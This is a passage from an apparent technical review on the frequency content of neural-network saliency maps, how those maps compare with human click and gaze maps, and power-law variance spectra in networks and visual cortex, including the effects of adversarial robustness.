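In one sense, the high frequencies in a gradient are real. Krishnamachari and colleagues proved that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the network's sensitivity to each wave in the image, and adversarial attacks that exploit those sensitivities do change its answers. The experiments on max-pooling do not contradict this, because a network with max-pooling does depend on which pixel has the largest value in each block, and an untrained network also has a true gradient.

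Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat smoothing as a loss of faithfulness. They measure an "explanation gap" by how far a method moves the expected frequency away from that of the raw gradient:

ΔEF = |EF(∇f) − EF(e)|

where ∇f is the gradient and e is the finished map. On the ReLU network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad had a gap of 0.104 and Grad-CAM 0.097. With the smoother activation function these fell to 0.005 and 0.025, because there was less fine detail to remove. The measure has a weakness, since it compares only one number from each spectrum. A phase-scrambled copy of the raw gradient would have a gap of zero and explain nothing.

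Muzellec and colleagues argue instead that the gradient's high frequencies are uninformative. They tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of a small image change ε, which is roughly ε·∇f(x). Filtering the gradient barely changed the error, whereas replacing it with zeros, noise or shuffled values made the error much larger. But ε·∇f(x) is a sum over frequencies, and a frequency contributes only if ε contains it. The test therefore shows that fine detail in the gradient matters little for the changes tested, and an adversarial change with plenty of fine detail could give a different result.

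Averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, changes the question in another way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the result as the gradient of a smoothed function, the network's average output over all noisy versions of the image. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, work out what this does when the method averages squared gradients. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid changes in the output, and averaging over noise of standard deviation σ suppresses them. Together they weight each frequency ω by

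ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

which peaks at ω = 1/(2√2πσ). Here ω describes how quickly the output fluctuates as a pixel's value changes. It is not a spatial frequency. Doubling the noise halves the frequency at the peak, so two settings of σ report on different aspects of the same network, and the paper proves that they can rank the same pixels in contradictory ways.

Recent methods differ in how they handle fine detail. Wróbel and colleagues split each transformer layer's gradient into the operation the layer applies to this input and the way that operation would change if the input changed. They discard the second part, average the first over small rotations and shifts of the image, and then add a low-pass step. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the path of Integrated Gradients so that coarse structure enters before fine detail. Part of its evidence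 is that its maps look cleaner, but a blur could also achieve this. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) keeps both low and high frequencies, perturbing them separately and giving each an adjustable weight.

Changing the network avoids the dispute, because the new network's raw gradient is smoother without a filter. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this with their activation function, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) did it by combining adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal maps. Neither method explains the original network. In the 2026 paper, adversarial training alone gave sparser maps that changed less under noise, but it could make the explanations less stable relative to the network's output. Adding the smoothing corrected that without lowering a faithfulness score.

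The evidence so far suggests that high-frequency content in a raw gradient accurately reflects how a network responds to tiny changes in its input, but that the architecture produces much of this content whether or not the network has learned anything. The content is therefore poor evidence about the scales at which a trained network finds objects. A filtered map may be a better guide to the effect of larger changes, but its spectrum isn't evidence about those scales either, because the researcher set it by choosing the filter.

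### Controls for a spectral comparison

Before interpreting a map's spectrum, a researcher should compute the same spectrum with randomized weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomizes the network from the top layer down and recomputes the map at each stage. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the test with FORGrad and found that FORGrad altered no method's result. The test is needed because faithfulness scores can miss this problem. In their table, Guided Backpropagation has a better faithfulness score on ResNet-50 than the plain gradient (0.31 against 0.18), although its maps barely depend on what the network learned.

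If randomizing the weights leaves the slope unchanged, training did not produce it. A change is harder to interpret. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights can make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. It notes that this effect depends on how the weights are drawn, so more than one scheme is worth trying. Filtering also complicates the comparison. A map that keeps only frequencies up to 5 cycles per image has about 80 independent values instead of 50,176, so two unrelated maps will typically correlate at around ±0.11 by chance.

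Phase scrambling each saliency map produces noise maps with the same spectrum, which can be used to test whether the spectrum alone explains a result. If the scrambled maps match natural images or people as well as the real ones do, the match gives no information about where the network found its evidence. Comparing the faithfulness scores of the real and scrambled maps also shows how much of a score comes from smoothness.

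The results should report the filter's cut-off with its units, the filter's shape, the score and images used to choose the cut-off, and whether the filter was applied to the gradient or to the finished map. The equivalent settings are the noise level and number of noisy copies for SmoothGrad, and the grid size for Grad-CAM. The results should also show the spectrum before and after filtering, because if only the filtered map resembles a natural image, the resemblance came from the filter.

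## Comparing saliency maps with the image regions people rely on

Shifting a saliency map sideways by *a* pixels, with whatever leaves one edge reappearing at the other, multiplies the Fourier coefficient of wave (u, v) by e^(−2πiua/N), where N is the map's width in pixels. This changes the wave's phase but not its amplitude. A map that marks a dog's face therefore has the same amplitude spectrum as a shifted copy that marks the wall beside the dog. To learn whether a network relies on the same parts of a picture as people do, researchers need maps from people and must compare the locations marked in both.

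### Collecting human importance maps

In a game called Clicktionary, one player clicks on the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as fast as possible. Another game, ClickMe, replaces the second player with a neural network, VGG16. In both, a pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked on it. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs and Clicktionary only 200, but Clicktionary's maps are more reliable, according to Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. ClickMe players may also learn to click on what helps VGG16, in which case the maps partly show what the network uses to identify objects.

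Clicks show what people believe is important, so Fel and colleagues also tested what people can use. They showed 199 online participants the 200 Clicktionary photographs with only the most important 1% to 100% of the object's pixels visible, on a background of phase-scrambled noise. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had 550 milliseconds in total to decide whether it contained an animal. This gives a curve of accuracy against the share of pixels revealed. Researchers can run the same test, which resembles the insertion score, on a network.

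Eye tracking records where people look, but people can also recognize things without looking straight at them. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues tracked the eyes of 49 students viewing 200 photographs. Some students described the scene, and the others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers blurred each student's gaze points into a heatmap. The two tasks' average heatmaps for the same photographs had a correlation of only 0.66, so a gaze heatmap depends on what the viewer is trying to do.

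A saliency map comes from one decision by one network, and it can highlight the background or a watermark if the network used it. Human maps usually average over several people, and click maps contain only what the players chose to mark. Any of these differences can cause a mismatch, as can the way the network processes images.

### Rank correlation and its ceilings

Most comparisons with click maps use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which replaces each map's pixel values with their ranks and computes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. This makes the score insensitive to a few extreme gradient values. But it also gives the order of unimportant pixels as much weight as the order of important ones, even though most of the background may have received no clicks.

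People disagree with one another, so researchers divide ρ by a measure of human agreement. Fel and colleagues split the ClickMe players into two random halves 1,000 times and found an average correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps. A network that scores 38% therefore has a raw correlation of about 0.25.

These ceilings underestimate the best score a network could achieve. Suppose each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent personal noise. If the maps of two half-groups correlate at r, the average over everyone has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.80 for r = 0.66. The shared pattern would correlate with that average at √0.80, or 0.89, so a network that reproduced the pattern perfectly would score about 135% of the ceiling.

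The problem is greater when the ceiling is the agreement between two individuals, as it is in Christian and colleagues' study. For one of their tasks, that ceiling is 0.272, and their best network reached 0.243, or 89% of it. On the same assumption, a perfect map of the shared pattern would reach √0.272, or about 0.52, and the network's score is less than half of that.

### More accurate networks and less human maps

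Fel and colleagues compared the input gradients of 84 networks with ClickMe maps. Agreement was highest for DenseNet121, at 38%, and declined among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which has an accuracy of 63%. The same trade-off between accuracy and agreement appeared with Clicktionary maps and in the test with partly revealed pictures.

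*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) is an update covering hundreds of networks, 111 of which had human-level accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet. Agreement with ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half the variance in the human maps, and then fell steeply. Linsley and colleagues propose that accurate networks exploit cues that people ignore, such as background textures. Fel and colleagues had also suggested that networks might learn shortcuts specific to ImageNet.

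The network at the peak was adversarially trained. Earlier experiments showed that adversarial training moves the input gradient towards low frequencies, and click maps are also smooth. Some of the network's advantage may therefore come from smoothness, although Linsley and colleagues smoothed every network's gradients.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found a related decline on a different measure, how well transformers match human judgements of distorted images. Larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation all reduced the match.

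A network's training objective seems to affect how closely its saliency maps match human ones. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 networks of the same design both to label images and to estimate how probable an image is. A weight α set the balance, from 0 (only labelling) to 1 (only estimating probability). Agreement with ClickMe maps peaked at α = 0.3 and was lower at both extremes. A different network, with α = 0.8, best matched human uncertainty about ambiguous pictures.

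The decline among accurate networks is well replicated across networks but less so across laboratories, since Thomas Serre is an author of all three ClickMe studies (Fel et al., Linsley et al. and Chang Ortega et al.). The most accurate networks in the 2025 update belong to the EVA family, whose newest named member dates from 2023, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds for today's large vision-language models.

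### Training networks on human maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to agree with people, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + L_CE + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's input gradient for an image and h is the ClickMe map. Pᵢ is a copy of the map blurred and shrunk i − 1 times, so highlighting roughly the right area lowers the loss even when the details are wrong. The function z gives each map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to important regions. L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

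In a vision transformer, harmonization raised agreement with ClickMe from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved ImageNet accuracy by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but hardly any accuracy.

The high agreement on ClickMe is unsurprising, because the training optimized it. The results on partly revealed pictures are stronger evidence, because the harmonized transformer's decisions also became much more like people's, although the training used no human decisions. That test is still not fully independent, because it reveals the regions that Clicktionary players marked, and harmonization teaches a network to rely on similar regions.

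### Where adversarial perturbations fall

Researchers can also test whether adversarial perturbations fall on the parts of a picture that people use. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, searching for the smallest perturbation that changed each answer. More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), but their perturbations agreed less with ClickMe maps (−0.53). The average correlation between perturbation and human map was 0.38 for MixNet-L (79.0% accuracy) and −0.15 for a giant EVA transformer (89.6% accuracy), so attacks on the EVA model tended to change pixels that people consider unimportant.

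Harmonization again improved both measures. A harmonized ResNet-50 tolerated smaller perturbations than an adversarially trained one (14.7 versus 24.0 on average) but was 14 percentage points more accurate. Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network.

Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks on the features people use are less dangerous, because they should disturb people too. They did not test this by showing the attacked pictures to people. These attacks also follow the input gradient, so their location partly repeats the saliency comparison and is weak independent evidence for it.

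General similarity to human vision also does not make a network hard to attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the robustness of 118 networks with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of them based on brain recordings or human behaviour. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, while similarity to human behaviour, also averaged, explained 7%, and only for the weakest attack.

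### How blur, centre bias and resolution inflate scores

Blurring removes noise that human maps do not contain. If a saliency map consists of a smooth signal plus independent noise in every pixel, the noise multiplies its correlation with a smooth human map by roughly

1/√(1 + n)

where n is the noise variance divided by the signal variance. With n = 3, the correlation is halved. Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels divides n by 16, and the factor rises to 0.92. A score of 0.25 would become 0.46 without any change in where the network found its evidence.

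Blur cannot create agreement on average between maps whose locations are unrelated, but centre bias can. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle and people click on it there, so a blob in the centre of every image scores well without using any information about the image. Fel and colleagues measured this by using the average ClickMe map as a prediction for each photograph, and only 42 of the 84 networks beat it.

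Map resolution has much the same effect as blur. Christian and colleagues took attention maps from four captioning networks, each on a 14 × 14 grid enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. The two networks with LSTM text generators, an older type, had diffuse maps that changed less between the two tasks than human fixations did, but they scored 81% to 89% of the human ceiling. The two with transformer text generators had sharper maps that changed more with the task, and they scored 47% to 74%. The order stayed the same when the researchers blurred each network's maps by the amount that worked best for that network, so blur alone does not explain the gap. But a rank correlation gives little credit for concentrating on the right spot.

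Scores for eye fixations have similar problems. The most common score, the AUC, is the probability that a pixel where someone looked has a higher value on the map than one where nobody looked. Chance is 0.5. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Claude all exceeded this level when asked where people would look. A centred blob usually exceeds it too, so this result shows little. Predictions of human gaze also do not explain the models' own decisions.

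### A null comparison for location

A fair baseline has the smoothness and centre bias of a human map but the wrong locations. The simplest way to build one is to pair each network map Mᵢ with the human map Hⱼ of a different image:

Δ = mean of ρ(Mᵢ, Hᵢ) − mean of ρ(Mᵢ, Hⱼ), for j ≠ i

Both averages use the same maps, so blur, resolution and centre bias affect them alike, and Δ measures agreement about the particular image. Choosing j from the same category is a stricter test because it also removes the effect of layouts common to that category, such as the layout most pictures of dogs share. The ceiling should be the Δ of people who did not contribute to H. Every network should have either the same blur or its own best blur, chosen on separate images.

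Phase-scrambled human maps are another baseline. They keep the spectrum of real human maps but have no centre bias. If a network's maps match the scrambled maps as well as they match the real ones, the network has matched only the scale of human maps.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tuned the attention weights of a vision transformer on human fixation maps and tuned a second copy on the same maps assigned to the wrong images. The first copy matched human fixations better on all five scores, so the fixation locations mattered. The second copy's attention still became more human-like in some ways. People attended more to living things than to other objects by a margin of 0.077, compared with 0.021 for the original transformer. Tuning raised the transformer's margin to 0.029 with correct maps and 0.025 with mismatched maps, so about half of the small gain did not depend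 on matching each image with its own map.

The better match with human gaze did not change accuracy on ordinary, corrupted or unfamiliar photographs. The equivalent procedure lowered a ResNet-50's correlation with human fixations from 0.39 to 0.11 and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

### Fixation models built from the spectrum

Before deep networks, several models predicted eye fixations directly from an image's amplitude spectrum. Their output is also called a saliency map, but it predicts what will attract the eye and does not explain a network's decision.

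The best-known method, spectral residual, assumes that the unusual parts of an image show up as departures from a smooth spectrum. It takes the logarithm of the amplitudes, subtracts a local average, and transforms the result back to an image using the original phases. In *Visual Saliency Based on Scale-Space Analysis in the Frequency Domain* (2016), Li, Levine and colleagues replaced the residual with random noise and got nearly the same map, so the residual itself contributed almost nothing. Both versions worked because they flattened the spectrum, which in a natural image weakens low frequencies and strengthens high ones. This amounts to detecting edges, and a simple edge filter followed by a blur worked about as well.

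Li and colleagues' model keeps some of the amplitude information. A repeated pattern, such as a row of identical bars, produces sharp spikes in the amplitude spectrum, while a single odd item does not. The model smooths the spectrum to flatten the spikes, then applies the inverse transform with the original phases, so the repeated pattern fades and the odd item stands out. A narrow smoothing kernel brings out large regions, and a wide one brings out small or textured regions. The model tries several widths and keeps the map with the lowest entropy, which is the least scattered one.

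They compared models on 120 photographs with eye-tracking data. Blur, centre bias and the treatment of borders all changed the scores dramatically, so they first gave each model the blur that worked best for it and equalized the other two. Their model scored higher than the older ones, but it failed on pictures where people looked at faces or text, which it could not recognize.

*A Psychophysiologically Oriented Saliency Map Prediction Model* (2020), by a different Li, shows the limits of both approaches. On 1,003 natural photographs, the smoothed-spectrum model had an AUC of 0.797, against 0.886 for DeepGaze II, a deep network trained on those photographs. On artificial displays with one odd item among many similar ones, the spectral model scored 0.780 and DeepGaze II only 0.645, below the 0.703 of a baseline that appears to be a centred blob. Spectral models are good at predicting what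 stands out from a regular pattern, but they give little indication of which parts of a dog people need to see to recognise it.

### How people read saliency maps

Researchers sometimes ask people whether a saliency map looks right instead of using human importance maps. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people Grad-CAM maps as a two-tone mask, contour lines or a heatmap, and asked whether the map was well aligned with the object. The type of display significantly changed people's judgements, and they used the extra detail in contours and heatmaps.

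People also accepted maps that spread beyond the object more readily than maps that missed part of it, and they preferred maps whose values were nearly all either high or low. A filter such as FORGrad, which spreads a map's values over a wider area, could therefore make a map more acceptable to people without making it more faithful.

Asking people to judge alignment favours maps that look sensible, because viewers would rate a faithful map as badly aligned if the model had based its decision on the background. A study that asks for people's opinions should at least display every method's maps in the same way, with fixed thresholds, and include maps made for other images to see how often people accept them.

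### Why the spectrum cannot replace the comparison

Much of the spectrum of a human importance map comes from how researchers make the map, so there is no fixed human spectrum for a saliency map to match. Christian and colleagues blurred gaze points with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 33.3 pixels. On a picture 640 pixels wide, that blur halves the amplitude at about 3.6 cycles per image and leaves practically nothing at 28. Halving the standard deviation would give a map with detail twice as fine from the same eye movements.

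The two human measures also conflict. People recognize objects using the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, but maps of where they look contain almost no energy in that band. A saliency map with its energy concentrated there would look nothing like a fixation map, even if it highlighted exactly the same places. Comparing spectra therefore cannot replace comparing the maps with human data. Spectra can help in choosing a common blur for the maps, but agreement must then be judged by location.

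## Comparing a model's internal representations with natural-image and cortical spectra

Unlike a saliency map, the activity inside a network often has no picture-like layout, so researchers compare it with natural images and with the brain in other ways. They can measure how the responses of a whole population of units vary from image to image, or they can synthesize images that the network responds to strongly and compute the spectra of those images. Researchers report power laws in both cases, but the first kind describes variation in the population's responses and the second describes the synthesized images.

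### Variance across the dimensions of a population

The power law for natural images relates power to spatial frequency. The power law for a population of neurons relates the variance of its responses to a rank. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) sets out the calculation. The researcher records every neuron's response to every image in a table with one row per image, subtracts each neuron's average response to get a table Â, and computes

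ÂᵀÂ = VΛVᵀ

Each column of V is a principal component, a pattern of activity across the neurons. Responses vary most along the first component. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The diagonal of Λ holds the variances λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, in falling order. The variance spectrum is a plot of λ_n against the rank n, and on logarithmic axes a straight line means that

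λ_n ∝ 1/n^α

The rank n is not a spatial frequency, but the two laws can be linked. Suppose a population simply copied the pixels of greyscale photographs. Its principal components would then be roughly the Fourier waves, each with variance proportional to 1/f^β. About πf² waves have a frequency below f, so a wave of frequency f has a rank of about πf², and

λ_n ∝ 1/n^(β/2)

A power slope of 2 therefore gives α = 1, and the slopes of 2 to 2.5 found for photograph collections give α = 1 to 1.25. So a population can have an exponent near 1 without doing any visual processing.

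### The 1/n law in mouse cortex

In 2019 Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the animals saw 2,800 ImageNet photographs, and found that the variance spectrum had an exponent of about 1. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) summarizes the experiment. The researchers used cross-validated PCA, showing each photograph twice and counting only the variance that the two showings shared, because random noise should differ between them. To rule out the possibility that the neural spectrum simply copied that of the photographs, they also flattened the photographs' spatial spectrum before showing them, and the exponent stayed near 1.

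Stringer and colleagues explained the exponent as a compromise between detail and smoothness. Neurons carry different information and can represent fine distinctions when the variance is spread evenly over many dimensions. If a few dimensions hold nearly all the variance, the neurons largely repeat one another, which protects the code against noise. They proved that a code cannot be smooth if its variance falls too slowly with rank, so a tiny change in the image can cause a large change in the response.

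A model in which neurons encode a single angle θ shows where the limit comes from. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, let the nth pair of neurons respond with n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ, so that the pair's variance falls as 1/n^α. A small change in θ changes the pair's response by an amount whose square is proportional to n² × n^(−α). Summed over the population, the squared sensitivity is

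S = Σ n^(2−α)

With an unlimited number of neurons, S is finite only if α is greater than 3. For stimuli that vary in D independent ways, the limit is

α_c = 1 + 2/D

Photographs vary in a great many ways, so their limit is close to 1, the value Stringer and colleagues measured. They also found steeper spectra for simpler stimuli, as the formula predicts. Kenneth Harris, a leader of the project, proposed in the Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest* (2019) that the law protects the brain from adversarial errors by keeping it from focusing too much on small details.

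Later work has cast doubt on both the measurement and the explanation. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) showed that cross-validated PCA is biased. It removes noise from the variances but not from the directions along which it measures them, so these directions differ from those in which the real signal varies most. In simulations, the method consistently underestimated the exponent. Pospisil and Pillow instead used unbiased formulas to estimate the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on, and then fitted a spectrum to them.

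When Pospisil and Pillow applied this method to the original seven recordings, no single power law fitted. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten dimensions and about 1.2 after that. The first ten dimensions held about 30% of the variance. Capturing 75% took 357 dimensions on average, whereas a 1/n law would have required 902. The smoothness limit applies only to the tail of the spectrum, and a tail exponent of 1.2 satisfies it, but the claim that the mouse's code lies exactly at the limit no longer holds. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise could explain the shape instead, citing Atick and Redlich's account of how noise shapes the best filter.

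Tatsukawa and Teramae dispute that a code beyond the limit works badly. They calculated its Fisher information, which determines how precisely a decoder could estimate θ. For small noise, it is

I = S/(σ₀² + σ₁²S)

where σ₀ is the noise in the neurons and σ₁ the noise in the stimulus. As S grows without limit, I levels off at 1/σ₁² and does not fall, because a decoder can rely on the coarse dimensions and ignore the oversensitive ones. In their account, the brain stays near the limit because a flatter spectrum would use more energy without providing more information. For artificial networks, this means that a low exponent need not make decisions fragile. That depends on how much the later layers use the fine dimensions. Any real network also has a finite number of units, so S is finite whatever the exponent.

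### Scale-free responses in human cortex

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked for a similar law in brain scans (fMRI) of people who each saw about 10,000 photographs. They used some of the photographs to find directions of activity that were shared across repeated showings, then measured the variance along those directions on other photographs. The variance followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, with an exponent of about 1.6. They call the responses scale-free because the spectrum has no cutoff that would give a natural number of dimensions. The law held in each person and in each visual area from V1 to V4.

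After rotating one person's data to match another's, the researchers found that people shared many of these dimensions. When they matched brains by anatomy alone, they detected only about ten. Gauthaman and colleagues point out that two people could have the same variance spectrum and still encode images along different dimensions, so matching spectra in a network and a brain do not show that they represent the same features.

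The exponent also depends on the method, so the human value of 1.6 cannot be compared directly with the mouse value of 1. In *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex* (2024), the same researchers applied one procedure to V1 in both species and found exponents of 1.19 for mice and 1.85 for people. They concluded that there is no universal exponent. But the two species followed similar laws when the researchers plotted the variance of each dimension against its spatial scale, the distance in brain tissue over which neighbouring neurons or patches of cortex are active together. This distance has no direct relation to spatial frequency in the image.

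A region at the front of the brain, outside the visual system, gave a signal about ten times weaker, but its spectrum had a similar shape. A power law therefore does not show that a population is visual. Whether a network's exponent "matches the brain" also depends on which target is used: 1, 1.2, 1.6 or 1.85.

### Robust networks and macaque V1

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, tested whether networks that resist adversarial attacks are more like V1. They compared 40 networks, 14 of which were trained for robustness, with recordings of 166 neurons in two macaques. For each network they chose the layer whose activity best predicted the neurons' responses.

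Predictivity is the correlation between the neural responses predicted from that layer and the recorded responses, corrected for noise in the recordings. It rose clearly with adversarial robustness (R = 0.772).

To find each unit's preferred spatial frequency, Kong and colleagues showed the networks small striped patches in ten orientations, ten frequencies and ten phases. They then compared the distribution of preferences with the one that De Valois and colleagues had measured in macaques. Many units preferred the finest patches, at 56 cycles per image, whereas few V1 neurons prefer such fine patterns. Robust networks had more units that preferred middle frequencies. Across the 40 networks, similarity to V1 in preferred frequency correlated with robustness (R = 0.544) and with predictivity (R = 0.663). Adversarial training made only a small difference to a given network. It raised the similarity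 score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 across repeated experiments.

The variance spectrum gave the weakest result. The macaque exponent was close to 1, though Kong and colleagues caution that 166 neurons may be too few to estimate it reliably. Exponents in the ResNets were well below 1, and adversarial training raised them only slightly. Across all 40 networks, the exponent correlated weakly with robustness (R = 0.362), and the correlation did not hold under a different regression method for choosing the V1-like layer. Kong and colleagues measured the macaque spectrum with cross-validated PCA. If that method underestimates exponents in macaques as it did in the mouse simulations, the gap between networks and brains is wider than they found.

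These results are weaker evidence about spatial frequency than they seem, partly because they depend on an assumption about viewing distance. Kong and colleagues assumed that each network's image spans 6.4 degrees, so 56 cycles per image equals 8.75 cycles per degree. Robust networks favour middle frequencies of around 3 cycles per degree, which is about 19 cycles per image. That is below the band of 28 to 56 cycles per image that people use to recognize objects, so on this assumption a network could become more like V1 while moving away from the human recognition channel.

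Kong and colleagues also interpret a slowly falling variance spectrum as a sign that the network encodes fine image detail, because later dimensions in mouse cortex carry finer features. But the spectrum is only loosely linked to fine detail. In the recordings that Pospisil and Pillow analysed, standard models of V1 cells, which describe a preferred orientation and spatial frequency, explained up to half the variance of some leading dimensions but often less than a quarter for the first. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), adds that both standard and deep-network models predict the leading dimensions more than 25% better than they predict single neurons. A score averaged over single neurons, like the one Kong and colleagues use, may therefore understate how well a network captures the activity that neurons share.

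The correlations across networks partly compare networks with and without robust training, so they could reflect anything else that robust training changes. In the comparison of 118 networks described earlier, Hoak and colleagues found that average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, whereas the correlation of 0.772 for V1 corresponds to about 60%. The difference may mean that V1 is a better guide to robustness than other visual areas, but the two studies also used different networks and attacks.

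A more direct test is to change a network's variance spectrum and see whether its robustness changes too. According to Kong and colleagues, *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* did this by adding a training penalty for spectra that depart from 1/n, and the networks became more robust. The study used small images of handwritten digits, so the result may not hold for photographs.

The variance spectrum also does not show whether a network responds best to images with natural statistics. *Comparing CNNs and the brain* (Claman, 2022) tested this on two older networks, AlexNet and VGG16, by changing the spectral slope of their input images. Most layers responded most strongly near the natural slope, as neurons in visual cortex tend to, while some early layers responded more strongly to higher frequencies. Claman calls the slope a power slope, but the natural value given, slightly above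 1, fits an amplitude slope.

### Images that a network confidently classifies

A researcher can use the network's gradient to make test images instead of choosing them in advance. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) did this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* to explore what they call a perceptual manifold, the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability. They started with an image of random pixels and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the probability of a class such as "cat", keeping every pixel between black and white, until the probability passed 90%. They repeated this from up to a million random images per class, for 18 networks trained on the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10.

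To count the dimensions that a set of images fills, they used the participation ratio,

d = (Σλ_j)²/Σλ_j²

where the λ_j are now the variances of the images' pixels along their principal components. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and equals the number of pixel values, D, if it is the same in every direction. A colour picture in CIFAR-10 has D = 3,072. A standard network's images filled about 3,060 of these dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

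Salvatore and colleagues then computed the images' spatial spectra. Images from standard networks had nearly flat spectra. Those from more robust networks had steeper spectra that were closer to the 1/f² law for power, but none reached it.

How much of this comes from the random starting images? Uniform random pixels have a flat spectrum and fill every dimension. They also have a participation ratio that one can calculate. For N samples of pure noise it is about

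D/(1 + D/N)

The table compares this value, for a million samples, with the reported dimensions.

| Images | Real photographs of one class | Network's images | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | about 10 | about 3,060 | 3,063 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 10 | about 250 | 3,063 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | about 20 | over 130,000 | about 130,800 |
| 224-pixel images, CLIP | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 130,800 |

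For standard networks, the count is what a million noise images would give without any network. CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions, gave essentially the same dimension for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of gibberish. The experiment does show that a standard network needs only a small change to almost any noise image to become confident in any class. That is a real weakness, but the flat spectrum is not further evidence of it. Random pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture have a total variance of 3,072/12 = 256. A change at the usual attack limit of 8/255 per pixel has a squared length of at most about 3, or about 1% of that variance, so it would hardly alter the spectrum.

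The results for robust networks are more informative, because their images had to move much further. The squared distance from start to finish was close to zero for the networks that filled the most dimensions and rose to about 600 for those that filled the fewest. Two unrelated noise images are about 512 apart on this scale. The steeper spectra of robust networks must therefore come from the networks themselves. But these spectra are not independent evidence, because the images were made by following the input gradient, and Krishnamachari and colleagues had already found that adversarial training concentrates that gradient at low frequencies.

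The gap between robust networks and the 1/f² law is harder to interpret. Some of the starting noise may survive in the finished image, which would flatten its spectrum. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes added more noise to get the procedure to work, mostly for the more robust networks, and this would have the same effect. They also required the networks to reach 90% confidence on the synthesized images. Robust networks typically reach only 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, so the synthesized images are more extreme than real examples.

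Starting from photographs would help to separate these effects. Salvatore and colleagues did so only to measure distance, and did not report the spectra. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely related to them across networks. A change too small to see would probably make a standard network confidently classify a photograph of a dog as a truck, and the changed image would keep the photograph's natural spectrum. The same network would therefore appear to have either a flat or a natural spectrum, depending on the starting image. The spectrum of the change, the finished image minus the starting one, would be a better measure.

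Image size also limits the finding. A 32-pixel image holds at most 16 cycles along each side, so the comparison covers only four octaves, all below the human recognition band. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the dimension counts on ImageNet but not the spectral analysis, so there is no spectral result for images large enough to contain that band.

Synthesized images with more natural spectra still did not vary as photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the synthesized images with those in real photographs, and even for the most robust networks the overlap was only slightly above chance. Recognizable animals appeared only in the classes that filled the fewest dimensions. Of the four networks whose images they show in detail, the one with the highest robust accuracy (71%) produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer in classes with 140, 133 and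 80 dimensions. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognizable.

### Feature visualization and imposed spectra

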